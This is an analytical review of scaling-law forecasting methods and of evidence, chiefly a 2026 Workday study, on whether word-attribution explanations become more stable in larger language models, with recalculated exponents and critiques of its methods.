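For the Qwen2.5 example, the hinted forecast was off by 3 points. In a training sweep called Delphi, the team used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times as many. That model solved 25.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. The hinted forecast was within 3 points of this score, while the standard forecast was 13 points too low. Across all the families and benchmarks they tested, the hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

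This is a large improvement, though an error of 4 points still matters when the true score is 12%. The method also needs worked solutions or a stronger model. Delphi was the only one of the five model families built as a training sweep. Random seeds mattered here too, with an average error on Delphi of 3.3 points when the team averaged over several seeds at most sizes and 10.2 points with one seed per size.

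*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. It can predict scores that level off or fall, but because it needs some earlier scores, it solves an easier problem than forecasting an ability that no model has yet shown.

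### Learning from models that already exist

Training a sweep is expensive, and hundreds of released models already have published scores. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which use these models instead of new training runs. The method assumes that a few underlying capabilities account for most of the differences between models' benchmark scores. With a single capability factor, it has two parts:

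capability = a · log(compute) + b

score = σ(c · capability + d)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The constants a and b are specific to a model family and describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability, while c and d are specific to a task. Researchers estimate the capability factor from scores on standard benchmarks and use it to predict scores on a new task. Families with different training data can therefore share one curve, and their combined results cover a much wider range of scale than most teams could afford to cover by training their own models.

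The drawback is that released models differ in more than scale. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after the main run can shift scores substantially without changing the recorded compute. It also cites evidence that training on test-like tasks can make scores look more predictable, and that it introduces differences between older and newer models. If newer models were trained more on exam questions, their capability factor and their score on another exam will rise together, even if that training improved little else. An observational law can still forecast well under these conditions, but it can't show that scale caused the improvement.

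### How often the right token ranks near the top

Some all-or-nothing measures do follow a smooth curve. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, measured how often the token that actually came next was among a model's k highest-ranked guesses. With k = 1, this is how often the model's first guess is right. Calling that share R and model size N, they found that

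−ln R ∝ N^(−α)

for 24 released models from four families. The fit score was about 0.99 out of 1 for k = 1 and at least 0.97 for k up to 100. The law broke down when k was 20,000 or more, close to the size of the vocabulary, probably because almost every token then counts as a success and noise decides the rest.

The exponent for k = 1 was below 0.1, so accuracy improves slowly with model size. With an exponent of 0.08, a model whose first guess is right 30% of the time would reach 37% with ten times the parameters and 43% with a hundred times. The formula has no floor, so it would eventually predict a first guess that is always right, which is impossible because ordinary text is never fully predictable.

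Yue and colleagues also use their law to explain emergence, by asking how often a model gets many tokens in a row right. They conclude that longer sequences make the jump sharper. But on a logarithmic size axis, longer sequences only move the jump to larger models under their formula, as they do under the one for ten-token answers.

### What a pass mark does to a trend

The rank measure changes smoothly even though each token either counts or doesn't, because ordinary text contains tokens of every difficulty. Zhao describes the general case as a hidden score that changes gradually and a benchmark that measures only how often that score exceeds a threshold. In the invented example below, the average hidden score rises by one point with every tenfold increase in model size, and the threshold is 3. In the first row, the questions are about equally hard, so the hidden scores stay close to the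 average (standard deviation 0.3), while in the second row the scores vary widely (standard deviation 2).

| Average hidden score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, similar questions | 0% | 0.04% | 50% | 99.96% | 100% |
| Pass rate, varied questions | 16% | 31% | 50% | 69% | 84% |

The first benchmark would show an emergent ability and the second a steady trend, although the models improve at the same rate in both. The first would also fail to register any progress below a score of 2 or above a score of 4.

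Limits at 0% and 100% can bend a trend even when there is no jump. If each tenfold increase in size halves the errors, accuracy might go from 60% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%. Progress appears to slow when plotted as accuracy, but the error rate forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. The flip rate, which records only whether an explanation's top word changed, has both a threshold and limits at 0% and 100%.

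Zhao advises anyone who finds a jump to try a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, and vary the prompts. But a continuous score is not necessarily a better measure of ability. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that all scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on a very hard exam and tried to rank them by their loss on the worked solutions. This ranking matched the true one no better than chance. The true ranking also depended on how success was defined, since ranking the models by average score and by whether they solved a problem at least once in 50 attempts gave two almost unrelated orders.

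## Measurements of explanation stability across released models

The evidence that larger models give more stable explanations comes from comparisons of released models. Its main measure, the flip rate, is all-or-nothing, like many benchmark scores. Researchers first used stability tests to judge explanation methods. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes how they looked for pairs of similar texts that got the same answer from a model but very different word scores. One program, ExplainFooler, searched for rewordings that disturbed the scores. Changing fewer than 10% of the words on average lowered the rank correlation between old and new scores by more than 20%, and the program's makers concluded that two popular methods were fragile.

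In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Workday turned the test around by keeping one explanation method and changing the model.

### How the Workday study worked

The team tested six models of two types. BERT and RoBERTa, with 110 and 125 million parameters, are encoders, in which each token can draw on the words both before and after it. An added layer turns the result into a label. Two sizes of Qwen 2.5 (7 and 14 billion parameters) and two of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) are decoders, the type that Kaplan and colleagues studied. The team gave the decoders a fixed prompt and read the probability of each label from their next-token predictions.

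The texts came from three standard data sets: SST-2 (short snippets of film reviews), AG News (news items on four topics) and IMDB (full-length film reviews). For each model and data set, the team applied six kinds of edit at three strengths to 200 texts. This gave 3,600 pairs of original and edited text, or 64,800 across all 18 combinations of model and data set. The edits to letters and words changed 5%, 10% or 20% of them. All the models received the same edited texts.

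Each word's importance is its leave-one-out score, the fall in the probability of the model's answer when the team deletes that word. In a text x, the word with the highest score is the explanation, written top(x), and in a tie the leftmost word wins. If x̃ is the edited version of x, the flip rate over N texts is

FR = (1/N) × Σ 1[top(x) ≠ top(x̃)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the top word has changed and 0 if it has not. The team scored the words of the edited text against the model's answer to that text. If an edit changes the model's answer, the two explanations are therefore about different answers.

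### Flip rates by model and data set

| Model | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 |
| RoBERTa | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Llama 8B | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 |
| Llama 70B | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 |

The top word changed in 47% of cases for the encoders and 12.5% for the decoders, a rate 73% lower. Among the decoders, this flip rate fell from 14.9% for the two smallest models to 11.9% at 14 billion parameters and 8.3% at 70 billion, a total drop of 44%.

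The gap between encoders and decoders is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the smallest decoder not only has 56 times as many parameters as RoBERTa but also differs in design, training and how it gives its answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that separating the causes would require smaller decoders or larger encoders.

Comparisons within the two decoder families give better evidence on the effect of size. Llama 70B had a lower flip rate than Llama 8B on every data set, by 32% on SST-2, 72% on AG News and 39% on IMDB. Qwen 14B's flip rate was 60% lower than Qwen 7B's on AG News, but only 1% lower on SST-2 and 5% lower on IMDB. On IMDB, the 95% interval for Qwen 7B's flip rate is 0.156 to 0.180, which includes Qwen 14B's rate of 0.159. That interval is probably too narrow, because it is about as wide as 3,600 independent cases would give, but the 3,600 cases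 come from only 200 texts.

### Which edits changed the explanation

| Edit | Encoders | Decoders | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 0.834 | 0.198 | 76% |
| Reordering nearby words | 0.692 | 0.221 | 68% |
| Swapping or deleting letters | – | – | 72–74% |
| Substituting synonyms, or translating into German and back | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 | 22–27% |

(The paper gives only the reduction for edits to letters.)

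The overall flip rate depends heavily on this mix of edits. In a test using only synonyms and translations, encoders and decoders would look almost equally stable. That result is odd, since translating a text into German and back can reword all of it. Word deletion, by contrast, makes some flips unavoidable, because at the strengths used, deleting words at random would remove the top word in roughly one case in ten.

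The breakdown by edit type compares encoders with decoders but doesn't separate the decoders by size, so it can't show whether Llama 70B's explanations are more stable than Llama 8B's under typos, missing words or both.

### Checks on the result

A larger model might keep the same explanation only because it keeps the same answer. To test this, the team recalculated the flip rate for only the cases where the edit did not change the predicted label. They also compared the five highest-ranked words before and after each edit. Their overlap score is the number of words the two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both, so lists with four words in common score 4/6, or 0.67.

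| Model | Label unchanged | Flip rate, all cases | Flip rate, same label | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.2% | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 100.0% | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 7B | 96.1% | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama 8B | 96.3% | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
| Qwen 14B | 96.8% | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
| Llama 70B | 98.5% | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

With the label held fixed, the flip rate still fell by 42% between the smallest decoders and Llama 70B, almost as much as before. By the same figures, when a decoder's label did change, its top word changed in well over half of cases. This check can't rule out effects of model confidence, although Zhang and colleagues also intended it to. A model's label can stay the same while its confidence moves from 60% to 99%, and all the word scores depend on that confidence.

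The top-five overlap followed the same trend more weakly, rising from 0.85 to 0.89. Within the Qwen family, it again improved only on AG News. It fell from 0.880 to 0.876 on SST-2 and barely changed on IMDB, from 0.858 to 0.859.

The team also tested a second explanation method, LIME, on 180 cases with BERT and SST-2. LIME removes many random combinations of words, fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, and uses the coefficients as word scores. It was even less stable than leave-one-out, with a flip rate of 0.744 against 0.589 on the same cases, so BERT's instability is not limited to leave-one-out. The team did not repeat the comparison on any decoder, so its evidence for a trend with size comes only from leave-one-out.

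The encoders almost never changed their label, but their explanations changed in nearly half of cases. Zhang and colleagues call this an "Inconsistency Paradox" and report that it mattered in Workday's own screening of personnel and financial records. Auditors there objected that correcting a typo could change the stated reason for a risk flag, though the paper gives no figures for this. The paper also does not say whether the team had first trained the encoders on these tasks. An untrained classifier might also give every text the same label, with nearly arbitrary word scores.

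### What the extra stability costs

The study recommends 70-billion-parameter models for audits and regulatory work, 7- and 8-billion ones for dealing with customers, and encoders where speed matters most. It lists their relative costs as 636, 64 and 1. These figures match the ratios of the parameter counts (70 billion divided by 110 million is 636), so they are probably not measurements of time or money. Leave-one-out needs the same number of queries for every model, so the query count does not affect the ratios.

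On these figures, moving from a 7- or 8-billion-parameter decoder to a 70-billion one costs ten times as much and prevents six or seven flips per hundred edits. The figures apply only to classification, and the team warns that extracting information, ranking, summarising and open-ended writing may behave differently.

### Explanations that models write themselves

Earlier in 2026, four members of the same team had tested explanations in ordinary prose. *RobustExplain* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same four decoders to explain shopping recommendations. The team invented 200 products and 100 customers, and gave each customer 10 to 50 past interactions. For 20 of the customers, each decoder explained why a product suited the customer, then explained it again after the team altered the customer's history.

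The team altered the customer histories in five ways, each at five strengths: adding random products, shuffling events, adding products from categories the customer rarely used, replacing part of the history with products from other categories, and removing details such as ratings and dates. This gave 500 pairs of explanations per model. The team scored each pair from 0 to 1 on four kinds of similarity and combined the four scores into a weighted average.

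| Model | Word counts | Keywords | Phrasing | Length | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.579 | 0.458 | 0.358 | 0.695 | 0.492 |
| Llama 8B | 0.583 | 0.461 | 0.362 | 0.698 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.612 | 0.489 | 0.387 | 0.721 | 0.519 |
| Llama 70B | 0.638 | 0.512 | 0.405 | 0.742 | 0.532 |

The models rank in the same order as in the flip-rate study, but the improvement is only 8%. The overall column is also inconsistent with the others. Llama 70B beats Qwen 7B by 0.047 to 0.059 on each of the four measures, so any weighted average must show a gap in that range, but the reported gap is 0.040.

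A more basic problem is that the alterations may not have caused most of the differences. The average score was 0.533 for the mildest alterations and 0.524 for the strongest. The strongest either added five random products, compared with one for the mildest, or replaced up to half of the history. If adding one random product lowered the similarity from 1 to about 0.53, adding four more should surely lower it further. A model may well word two explanations of the same unaltered history differently, and the paper gives no score for such pairs. The larger models could therefore score higher only because they word their explanations more uniformly.

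Some of the changes were also appropriate. In one example, a customer who mostly bought electronics received a recommendation for a smartphone. After the team added random books and household goods to the history, the explanation mentioned browsing in several categories, which was now true. *RobustExplain* notes that a middling score may reflect a proper response to new information. Correcting a typo in a film review, by contrast, gives the model no new information.

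Leading commercial models can also change their self-explanations when only the wording of their context has changed. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) asked four models from 2025 to rate how aversive they found their situation during a task. The models could use a tool called "reset_state", which had no effect on the task. After they used it, the average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, from 4.66 to 3.14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 4.52 to 3.14 for Grok 4 and from 2.08 to 1.72 for GPT-5.1. The experiment did not compare model sizes within a family, so it can't show how stability changes with size.

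### Word scores in other models

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) found no advantage in explanation stability for a 70-billion-parameter model. The gSMILE method removes or replaces words in a prompt, measures how much the meaning of the generated text changes, and then fits a linear formula that scores each word in the prompt. To test stability, the researchers added one token to the end of each of ten prompts and measured the overlap between the sets of important words before and after.

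The average overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of their models, so these results can't show whether overlap changes with model size. Ten prompts is also a very small sample, and the method is noisy. When Dehghani and colleagues explained one unchanged prompt ten times, the standard deviation of the word scores was 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude and 0.066 for Llama. Some of the apparent instability of Llama and Claude may therefore come from this noise rather than from adding a token.

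Tests on encoders are no more conclusive. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) found that a larger pretrained encoder gave slightly more stable explanations, but the improvement was not significant. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) scored three encoders before and after paraphrasing. On the SST-2 test texts, the stability score fell from 0.110 to 0.095 for BERT, from 0.200 to 0.179 for RoBERTa and from 0.006 to 0.005 for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The smallest model had by far the lowest score, but RoBERTa scored almost twice as high as BERT, which is nearly the same size, so differences in training can matter a great deal. In the Workday results, RoBERTa was also clearly more stable than BERT on SST-2, but it was less stable on AG News.

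Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, used models better suited to isolating the effect of size. Meta trained the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 separately, using the same procedure and text. The researchers trained each version further on two tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. They explained the models' answers with LIME and SHAP, a related method that averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words.

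The most important words generally overlapped little between model sizes, even in the question task, where the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models were almost equally accurate (89.0% and 89.1%). If explanations become more stable in larger models because they approach one correct set of word scores, the larger models' explanations should be fairly similar. The low overlap is only weak evidence against that idea, because copies of a single model that differ only in their random seed can also rank words differently. Rai and colleagues measured agreement between models and did not test how each model responds to edits. A straightforward next experiment would be to add typos to the texts and repeat the analysis on the same three models.

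### Stable answers

Researchers have better evidence on whether a model's answers stay the same. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on paraphrased questions from four data sets. Larger models were more accurate and more consistent. Letting them reason at length before answering also improved consistency, although many answers still changed. A flip-rate study with six sizes from one family would be much more informative than the Workday study's two pairs.

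*FLUKE* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on mathematics word problems. It edited the problems in 11 ways and scored how much each edit disrupted the answers. The average score was 10.4% for the smallest model, 3.8% for the middle one and 5.4% for the largest. Spelling changes scored 10% at 8 billion parameters and 2% at both larger sizes, while negation stayed difficult throughout, at 22%, 17% and 18%. The Workday study used the same 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, and nearly all of the improvement in *FLUKE* occurs between those two sizes. Explanation stability might also level off above 70 billion parameters, but the Workday study included no larger model.

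### Stable beliefs

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied whether a model still treats a statement as true when considering it alongside others. If a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" when considering each alone, but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

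They define the stability of a belief P as

γ(P) = share of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t.

Here x ranges over every other statement the model does not consider false, Pr(P | x) is the estimated probability the model assigns to P given x, and t is the lowest probability of truth among the statements it believes. A score of 0.8 means that the model still believes P given 80% of the other statements. To estimate the probabilities, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. They also applied the probes to the model's activity on sentences of the form "Given x, P".

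A belief is what the model accepts, while an explanation gives the reason for its answer, so one can be stable without the other. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive with probability 0.90. Deleting "moving" lowers this to 0.85, and deleting "tender" lowers it to 0.86, so "moving" is the most important word. After a typo elsewhere in the review, the two figures become 0.86 and 0.85. The classifier still calls the review positive, but the most important word is now "tender". In another review, one word might remain the most important by a wide margin through every edit while the verdict switches from positive to negative. The two kinds of stability are related because leave-one-out scores are differences between the probabilities of an answer. If those probabilities change erratically, the scores probably will too.

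Dies and colleagues tested 12 models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They found that belief stability was not consistently related to parameter count or number of layers. Some of the smallest models had less stable beliefs about cities and medicines than their larger relatives, but this pattern was uneven and largely disappeared for word meanings. Models of the same nominal size could differ substantially in stability.

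The measure is related to how models respond when challenged. The researchers paired beliefs that a model held with nearly equal probability, then challenged the model on each belief three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, support for the less stable beliefs moved more on average. The effect was often small, and the 95% interval excluded zero in the expected direction in only 11 of the 36. The absolute scores also depend on the method used to estimate the probabilities, since a second method moved most scores towards 1.

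Post-training appeared to affect stability more consistently than model size did. The researchers compared models before and after instruction training, and the instruction-trained version had more stable beliefs in 28 of 36 comparisons. Developers may not give every size in a family the same instruction training, so differences between released models that seem to come from size could come from that training instead.

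## Whether the explanation-stability trend is a scaling law

The Workday team compared its result to Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws because flip rates fell as the decoders grew. Its published numbers show a trend with scale in two model families but can't establish that it follows a power law. The exponents and forecasts below are this report's calculations from those numbers.

### Two sizes per family

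Zhang and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama and two of Qwen. Two points fix a power law without a floor exactly, so nothing is left over to test it. The exponent follows directly from the flip rates (FR) and the parameter counts (N):

b = ln(FR_small / FR_large) / ln(N_large / N_small)

For Llama this is ln(0.150/0.083) / ln(70/8) = 0.27, which means that ten times the parameters would cut the flip rate roughly in half.

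| Implied exponent | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 to 70 billion | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Qwen, 7 to 14 billion | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The two families agree on average but differ in almost every other respect. Halving the flip rate takes 1.7 times as many parameters with an exponent of 1.32, but about a quadrillion times as many with an exponent of 0.02. The average is also a poor test for a scaling law, because the average of several power laws with different exponents is not itself a power law.

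Sampling error widens the range of exponents further. The 95% intervals for Llama's average flip rates are 0.14 to 0.16 for the smaller model and 0.07 to 0.09 for the larger. Pairing opposite ends of these intervals gives exponents from 0.20 to 0.38. The same calculation for Qwen gives exponents from 0 to 0.68. Pairing opposite ends exaggerates the uncertainty, although the intervals themselves are probably too narrow.

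The exponent also depends on the measure of instability. If instability is the share of overlap lost among the five highest-ranked words, the averages give exponents of 0.16 for Llama and 0.17 for Qwen, just over half those for the top word alone.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, point out that one can always fit a power law, whatever process produced the data. They drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution. All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, and with so few values their test could not reject a power law for any of them. Their formulas are for distributions, such as the populations of cities, and don't carry over to trends with model size. But their advice to test the power law against other plausible curves, with enough data to rule out the wrong ones, still applies.

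*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) fitted laws for ordinary loss only to families with at least three models, and recommended five as "a safe bet". It also had many measurements from during each training run, while the Workday study has one flip rate per model and data set.

### Three curves through the same points

Three curves match Llama's average flip rates at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. The first falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in size. The second is a power law, and the third is a power law that levels off at 0.075.

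| Parameters | 1 billion | 8 billion | 24 billion | 70 billion | 700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log size | 0.214 | 0.150 | 0.116 | 0.083 | 0.012 |
| Power law | 0.265 | 0.150 | 0.111 | 0.083 | 0.044 |
| Power law with a floor of 0.075 | 0.716 | 0.150 | 0.099 | 0.083 | 0.076 |

At 700 billion parameters the forecasts differ by a factor of six. A company deciding whether to pay for the larger model would expect nearly perfect stability under the first curve and almost no improvement under the third. The straight line can't hold beyond about a trillion parameters, where it reaches zero. The floor of 0.075 is arbitrary, since any floor below 0.083 would fit equally well.

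A third Llama model between the existing two would not help much, because at 24 billion parameters the straight line and the power law differ by 0.005, about one standard error even for 3,600 independent cases. A model with 1 billion parameters would separate all three curves and take far less compute to run, provided its makers had trained it the same way as the others.

### The best case for a law

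Extrapolating from the Llama models gives a better argument for the claim than the one in the paper. The power law through the two Llama models, extended back to the sizes of the encoders, predicts an average flip rate of 0.48 for BERT and 0.47 for RoBERTa. The measured rates are 0.475 and 0.465.

This is a close match for a curve fitted to two models more than sixty times as large. The same curve comes within about 8% of both Qwen models. The straight line in log size does much worse, predicting 0.28 for BERT, and the curve with a floor of 0.075 predicts an impossible rate above 1. Holding the predicted label fixed also brings the two families' exponents closer together, to 0.26 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. On this reading, a single law covers all six models. Size would then explain the gap between encoders and decoders, and their difference in design would hardly matter.

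The match disappears when one repeats the calculation for each data set.

| Flip rate | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, predicted from Llama | 0.32 | 1.38 | 0.50 |
| BERT, measured | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa, predicted from Llama | 0.31 | 1.28 | 0.49 |
| RoBERTa, measured | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The AG News prediction is wrong, and it is also impossible because a flip rate can't exceed 1. Averaging BERT's three predictions gives 0.73, well above the 0.48 obtained by fitting the averages first.

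One could replace the power law with a curve that respects the limit, for example by letting the odds of a flip (flips divided by non-flips) follow a power law. For BERT on AG News, where the original prediction was worst, that curve predicts 0.65, which is possible but still much too high. It also lowers the prediction for BERT's average from 0.48 to 0.40, losing the match that made the argument attractive.

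The original agreement could easily be due to chance. Within the sampling intervals for the two Llama models, the prediction for BERT's average ranges from 0.34 to 0.82. The top-five measure shows no such agreement. The Llama line predicts a loss of overlap of about 0.30 for BERT and 0.29 for RoBERTa, but the team measured 0.38 and 0.40.

### Ties that look like stability

The trend might also come partly from how the team counted flips. The paper gives too little detail to confirm or rule out the possibilities that follow.

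Zhang and colleagues broke ties with a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost word, so that arbitrary ordering would not inflate the flip rate, but the rule can also deflate it. Suppose a model calls a review positive with a probability that rounds to 1.000, and deleting any one word leaves the rounded figure unchanged. Every word then scores zero, so the rule picks the first word. If the same thing happens after a typo is added, the rule picks the first word again. The flip rate counts this as a stable explanation, although the scores contain no information about which word mattered.

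Decoders are plausible candidates for such saturation. According to *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026), modern language models tend to be overconfident when they classify text. *The Silent Vote* (2026) attributes part of this overconfidence to considering only a short list of labels. If a model spreads its probability over "positive", "favourable" and "good", and the program discards everything except "positive" and "negative", rescaling raises the probability of "positive". The Workday team rescaled its decoders' probabilities over the label set in this way. However, the experiments in *The Silent Vote* used only small models, so they don't show whether the effect grows with size.

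If the share of saturated texts does grow with model size, ties could produce the whole size trend. For example, if saturated texts never flip and all other texts flip 20% of the time at either size, Llama 8B's flip rate of 0.150 would require 25% of texts to be saturated, and Llama 70B's rate of 0.083 would require 58%. These shares are hypothetical, and exact ties would occur only if the calculation rounds somewhere. The paper reports neither the tie rate nor the distribution of confidence, so readers can't tell how close these shares are to the real ones.

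The team's two checks don't settle the matter. A saturated model's label doesn't change, so counting only cases with unchanged labels still includes the saturated ones. The top-five overlap has a similar weakness, because when every word ties, the top five are always the leftmost five.

Llama 70B's top word was more stable on AG News than on the other data sets, with a flip rate of 0.031, but its top-five overlap was lowest there, at 0.873. A harmless explanation would be that one topic word was decisive and the next several were nearly irrelevant. Checking the word scores would show whether this is true.

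### Words or positions

The paper describes the flip rate as how often the most important word changes, but its formula compares that word's position in the text. If the most important word is "moving", the fourth word, and an edit deletes the first word, "moving" becomes the third word. The formula then counts a flip even though the explanation is the same.

This could matter a great deal. Suppose the most important word never changes and is equally likely to be anywhere in a text of n words. If an edit deletes k words at random, the important word survives in its old position with probability

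(n − k) / (n·(k + 1)).

At the study's three strengths (5%, 10% and 20% of words), this gives an average flip rate of 69% for texts of 20 words, 80% for 40 words and 95% for 200 words. The mean of the three is 81%, close to the 83% that Zhang and colleagues measured for encoders under word deletion. Shifting positions could therefore account for nearly all of the measured rate, even if the explanations had been perfectly stable. It could also help explain why encoders did worst on IMDB, the data set with the longest texts. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that encoders spread importance over more words in a long text.

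The decoders fit this account less easily. Their flip rate under word deletion was only 20%, and comparing positions would produce a rate that low only if their top words were usually near the start of the text, which is where the rule of choosing the leftmost word in a tie would put them.

Perhaps the team's program compared the words themselves. Deletion would then force a flip only when it removed the top word, in roughly 12% of cases, and the decoders' 20% flip rate would make sense. But the results for letter edits would then be hard to explain. At the same three strengths, random letter changes would alter a six-letter word about half the time, and an exact comparison would treat "moving" and "mvoing" as different words. Yet the decoders' flip rate for letter edits was at most 28%, since it was at least 72% below the encoders' rate.

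A program that tracked each word through the edit would avoid both problems. The paper doesn't describe one, though the team may well have used it. Rewriting a sentence usually shifts its words, so comparing positions would probably have produced many flips when sentences were translated into German and back. Flips occurred in only 2% to 3% of these cases, which suggests that the team didn't compare positions, though the translations may have come back almost unchanged.

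All the models received the same edits, so position shifts would affect the size trend only if larger models' top words were nearer the start of the text. Otherwise, the shifts matter mainly for the comparison with encoders.

The unavoidable flips from deleting the top word are a smaller problem, and they make the trend look weaker. Averaged over all six kinds of edit, they add about 0.02 to every flip rate. Subtracting this raises Llama's exponent from 0.27 to 0.33. Rounding also affects all the models about equally. It lowers their flip rates on short texts because, by the paper's formula, a 5% edit to a text of fewer than 20 words changes no words.

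### Encoders that never changed their answer

The encoder results raise a separate doubt. RoBERTa's label consistency was 1.000 on all three data sets, and BERT's was 1.000 on SST-2. A score that rounds to 1.000 means that at most one label changed in 3,600 edited texts.

Earlier experiments found much less robustness than this. In *Noisy Text Data* (2020), BERT's score on SST-2 fell from 0.89 on clean text to 0.80 with errors in 5% of characters, 0.70 with 10% and 0.54 with 20%. If those scores are accuracies, the errors must have changed at least 9%, 19% and 35% of BERT's labels. Letter edits made up a third of the Workday cases, so comparable damage would have limited BERT's overall consistency on SST-2 to at most about 0.93. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, cites tests in which misspellings reduced RoBERTa's accuracy by 33% in text classification and 30%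 in sentiment analysis. It also describes an older study in which classifying texts by topic worked surprisingly well despite heavy noise. That might help explain the results on AG News, which is a topic task, but not those on the film reviews.

As noted earlier, the encoders may not have been trained for these tasks. Such an encoder could be perfectly consistent by giving every text the same label. Accuracy figures would reveal this, but the paper reports none for the three data sets. Zhang and colleagues say that encoders met accuracy thresholds in Workday's own applications, but those were different tasks.

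If the encoders made the same prediction for every input, that would not affect the trend among decoders. But it would undermine the gap between encoders and decoders, as well as the best case for a single law, because the Llama line would then have matched the flip rates of classifiers that had learned nothing.

Decoders need a separate accuracy check. Their label probabilities come from next-token predictions, but according to *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026), the first token may belong to a preamble such as "The answer is" rather than to the label. The program would then compare only the small probabilities left for the labels. If smaller models follow the prompt less reliably, that alone could make their scores noisier, and the size trend would partly reflect how well models follow instructions.

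### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would start with a training sweep, because the Llama and Qwen pairs may differ in post-training as well as in size. To separate size from design, researchers could start with the Ettin models. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) introduced these models, which come in pairs of one encoder and one decoder at six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The models in each pair share their data and layout and differ only in the training objective and in whether each token can attend to later ones.

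The power law fitted to the Llama models predicts an average flip rate of about 0.80 at 17 million parameters, 0.44 at 150 million and 0.26 at 1 billion. If size explains the Workday gap, the encoder and decoder in each pair should have similar flip rates. Researchers would have to train both on the classification tasks in the same way and report their accuracy. All the models in the suite are much smaller than the smallest Workday decoder, which has 7 billion parameters, so testing the law itself would require a sweep that includes larger models.

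The number of model sizes needed depends on how noisy the measurements are. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) fitted curves to GPT-3's benchmark scores at seven sizes and forecast the score at the eighth. This worked for some tasks, but for many others they judged that they would need considerably more than seven sizes because scores varied too much between training runs. Flip rates may well be as noisy as these scores.

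*Small-Scale Experiments* recommends testing a few well-separated model sizes rather than many similar ones. It also reports that even with 128 runs spread over four small sizes, estimates of the floor in the loss varied wildly from sample to sample. A floor in the flip rate will probably be just as hard to estimate. Tuning matters too, because the loss law became accurate only after the researchers had tried 256 training configurations per size. Small models are the most sensitive to poor settings, so a badly tuned sweep could make their explanations look unstable and exaggerate the benefit of size.

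Some model sizes need several random seeds. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared ten variants of one model on ten sentences, ranking words by how much attention they received. For 88% of neighbouring word pairs, the order of importance reversed in more than a tenth of comparisons. Attention scores are not leave-one-out scores, but a similar amount of variation could hide the difference between two model sizes. Choshen and colleagues advise spending a limited budget on more sizes instead of repeated seeds. That is sensible for loss, where the variation between seeds is roughly known, at up to about 4%, but for flip rates it has to be measured first. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty pretraining runs, is a precedent for this much repetition.

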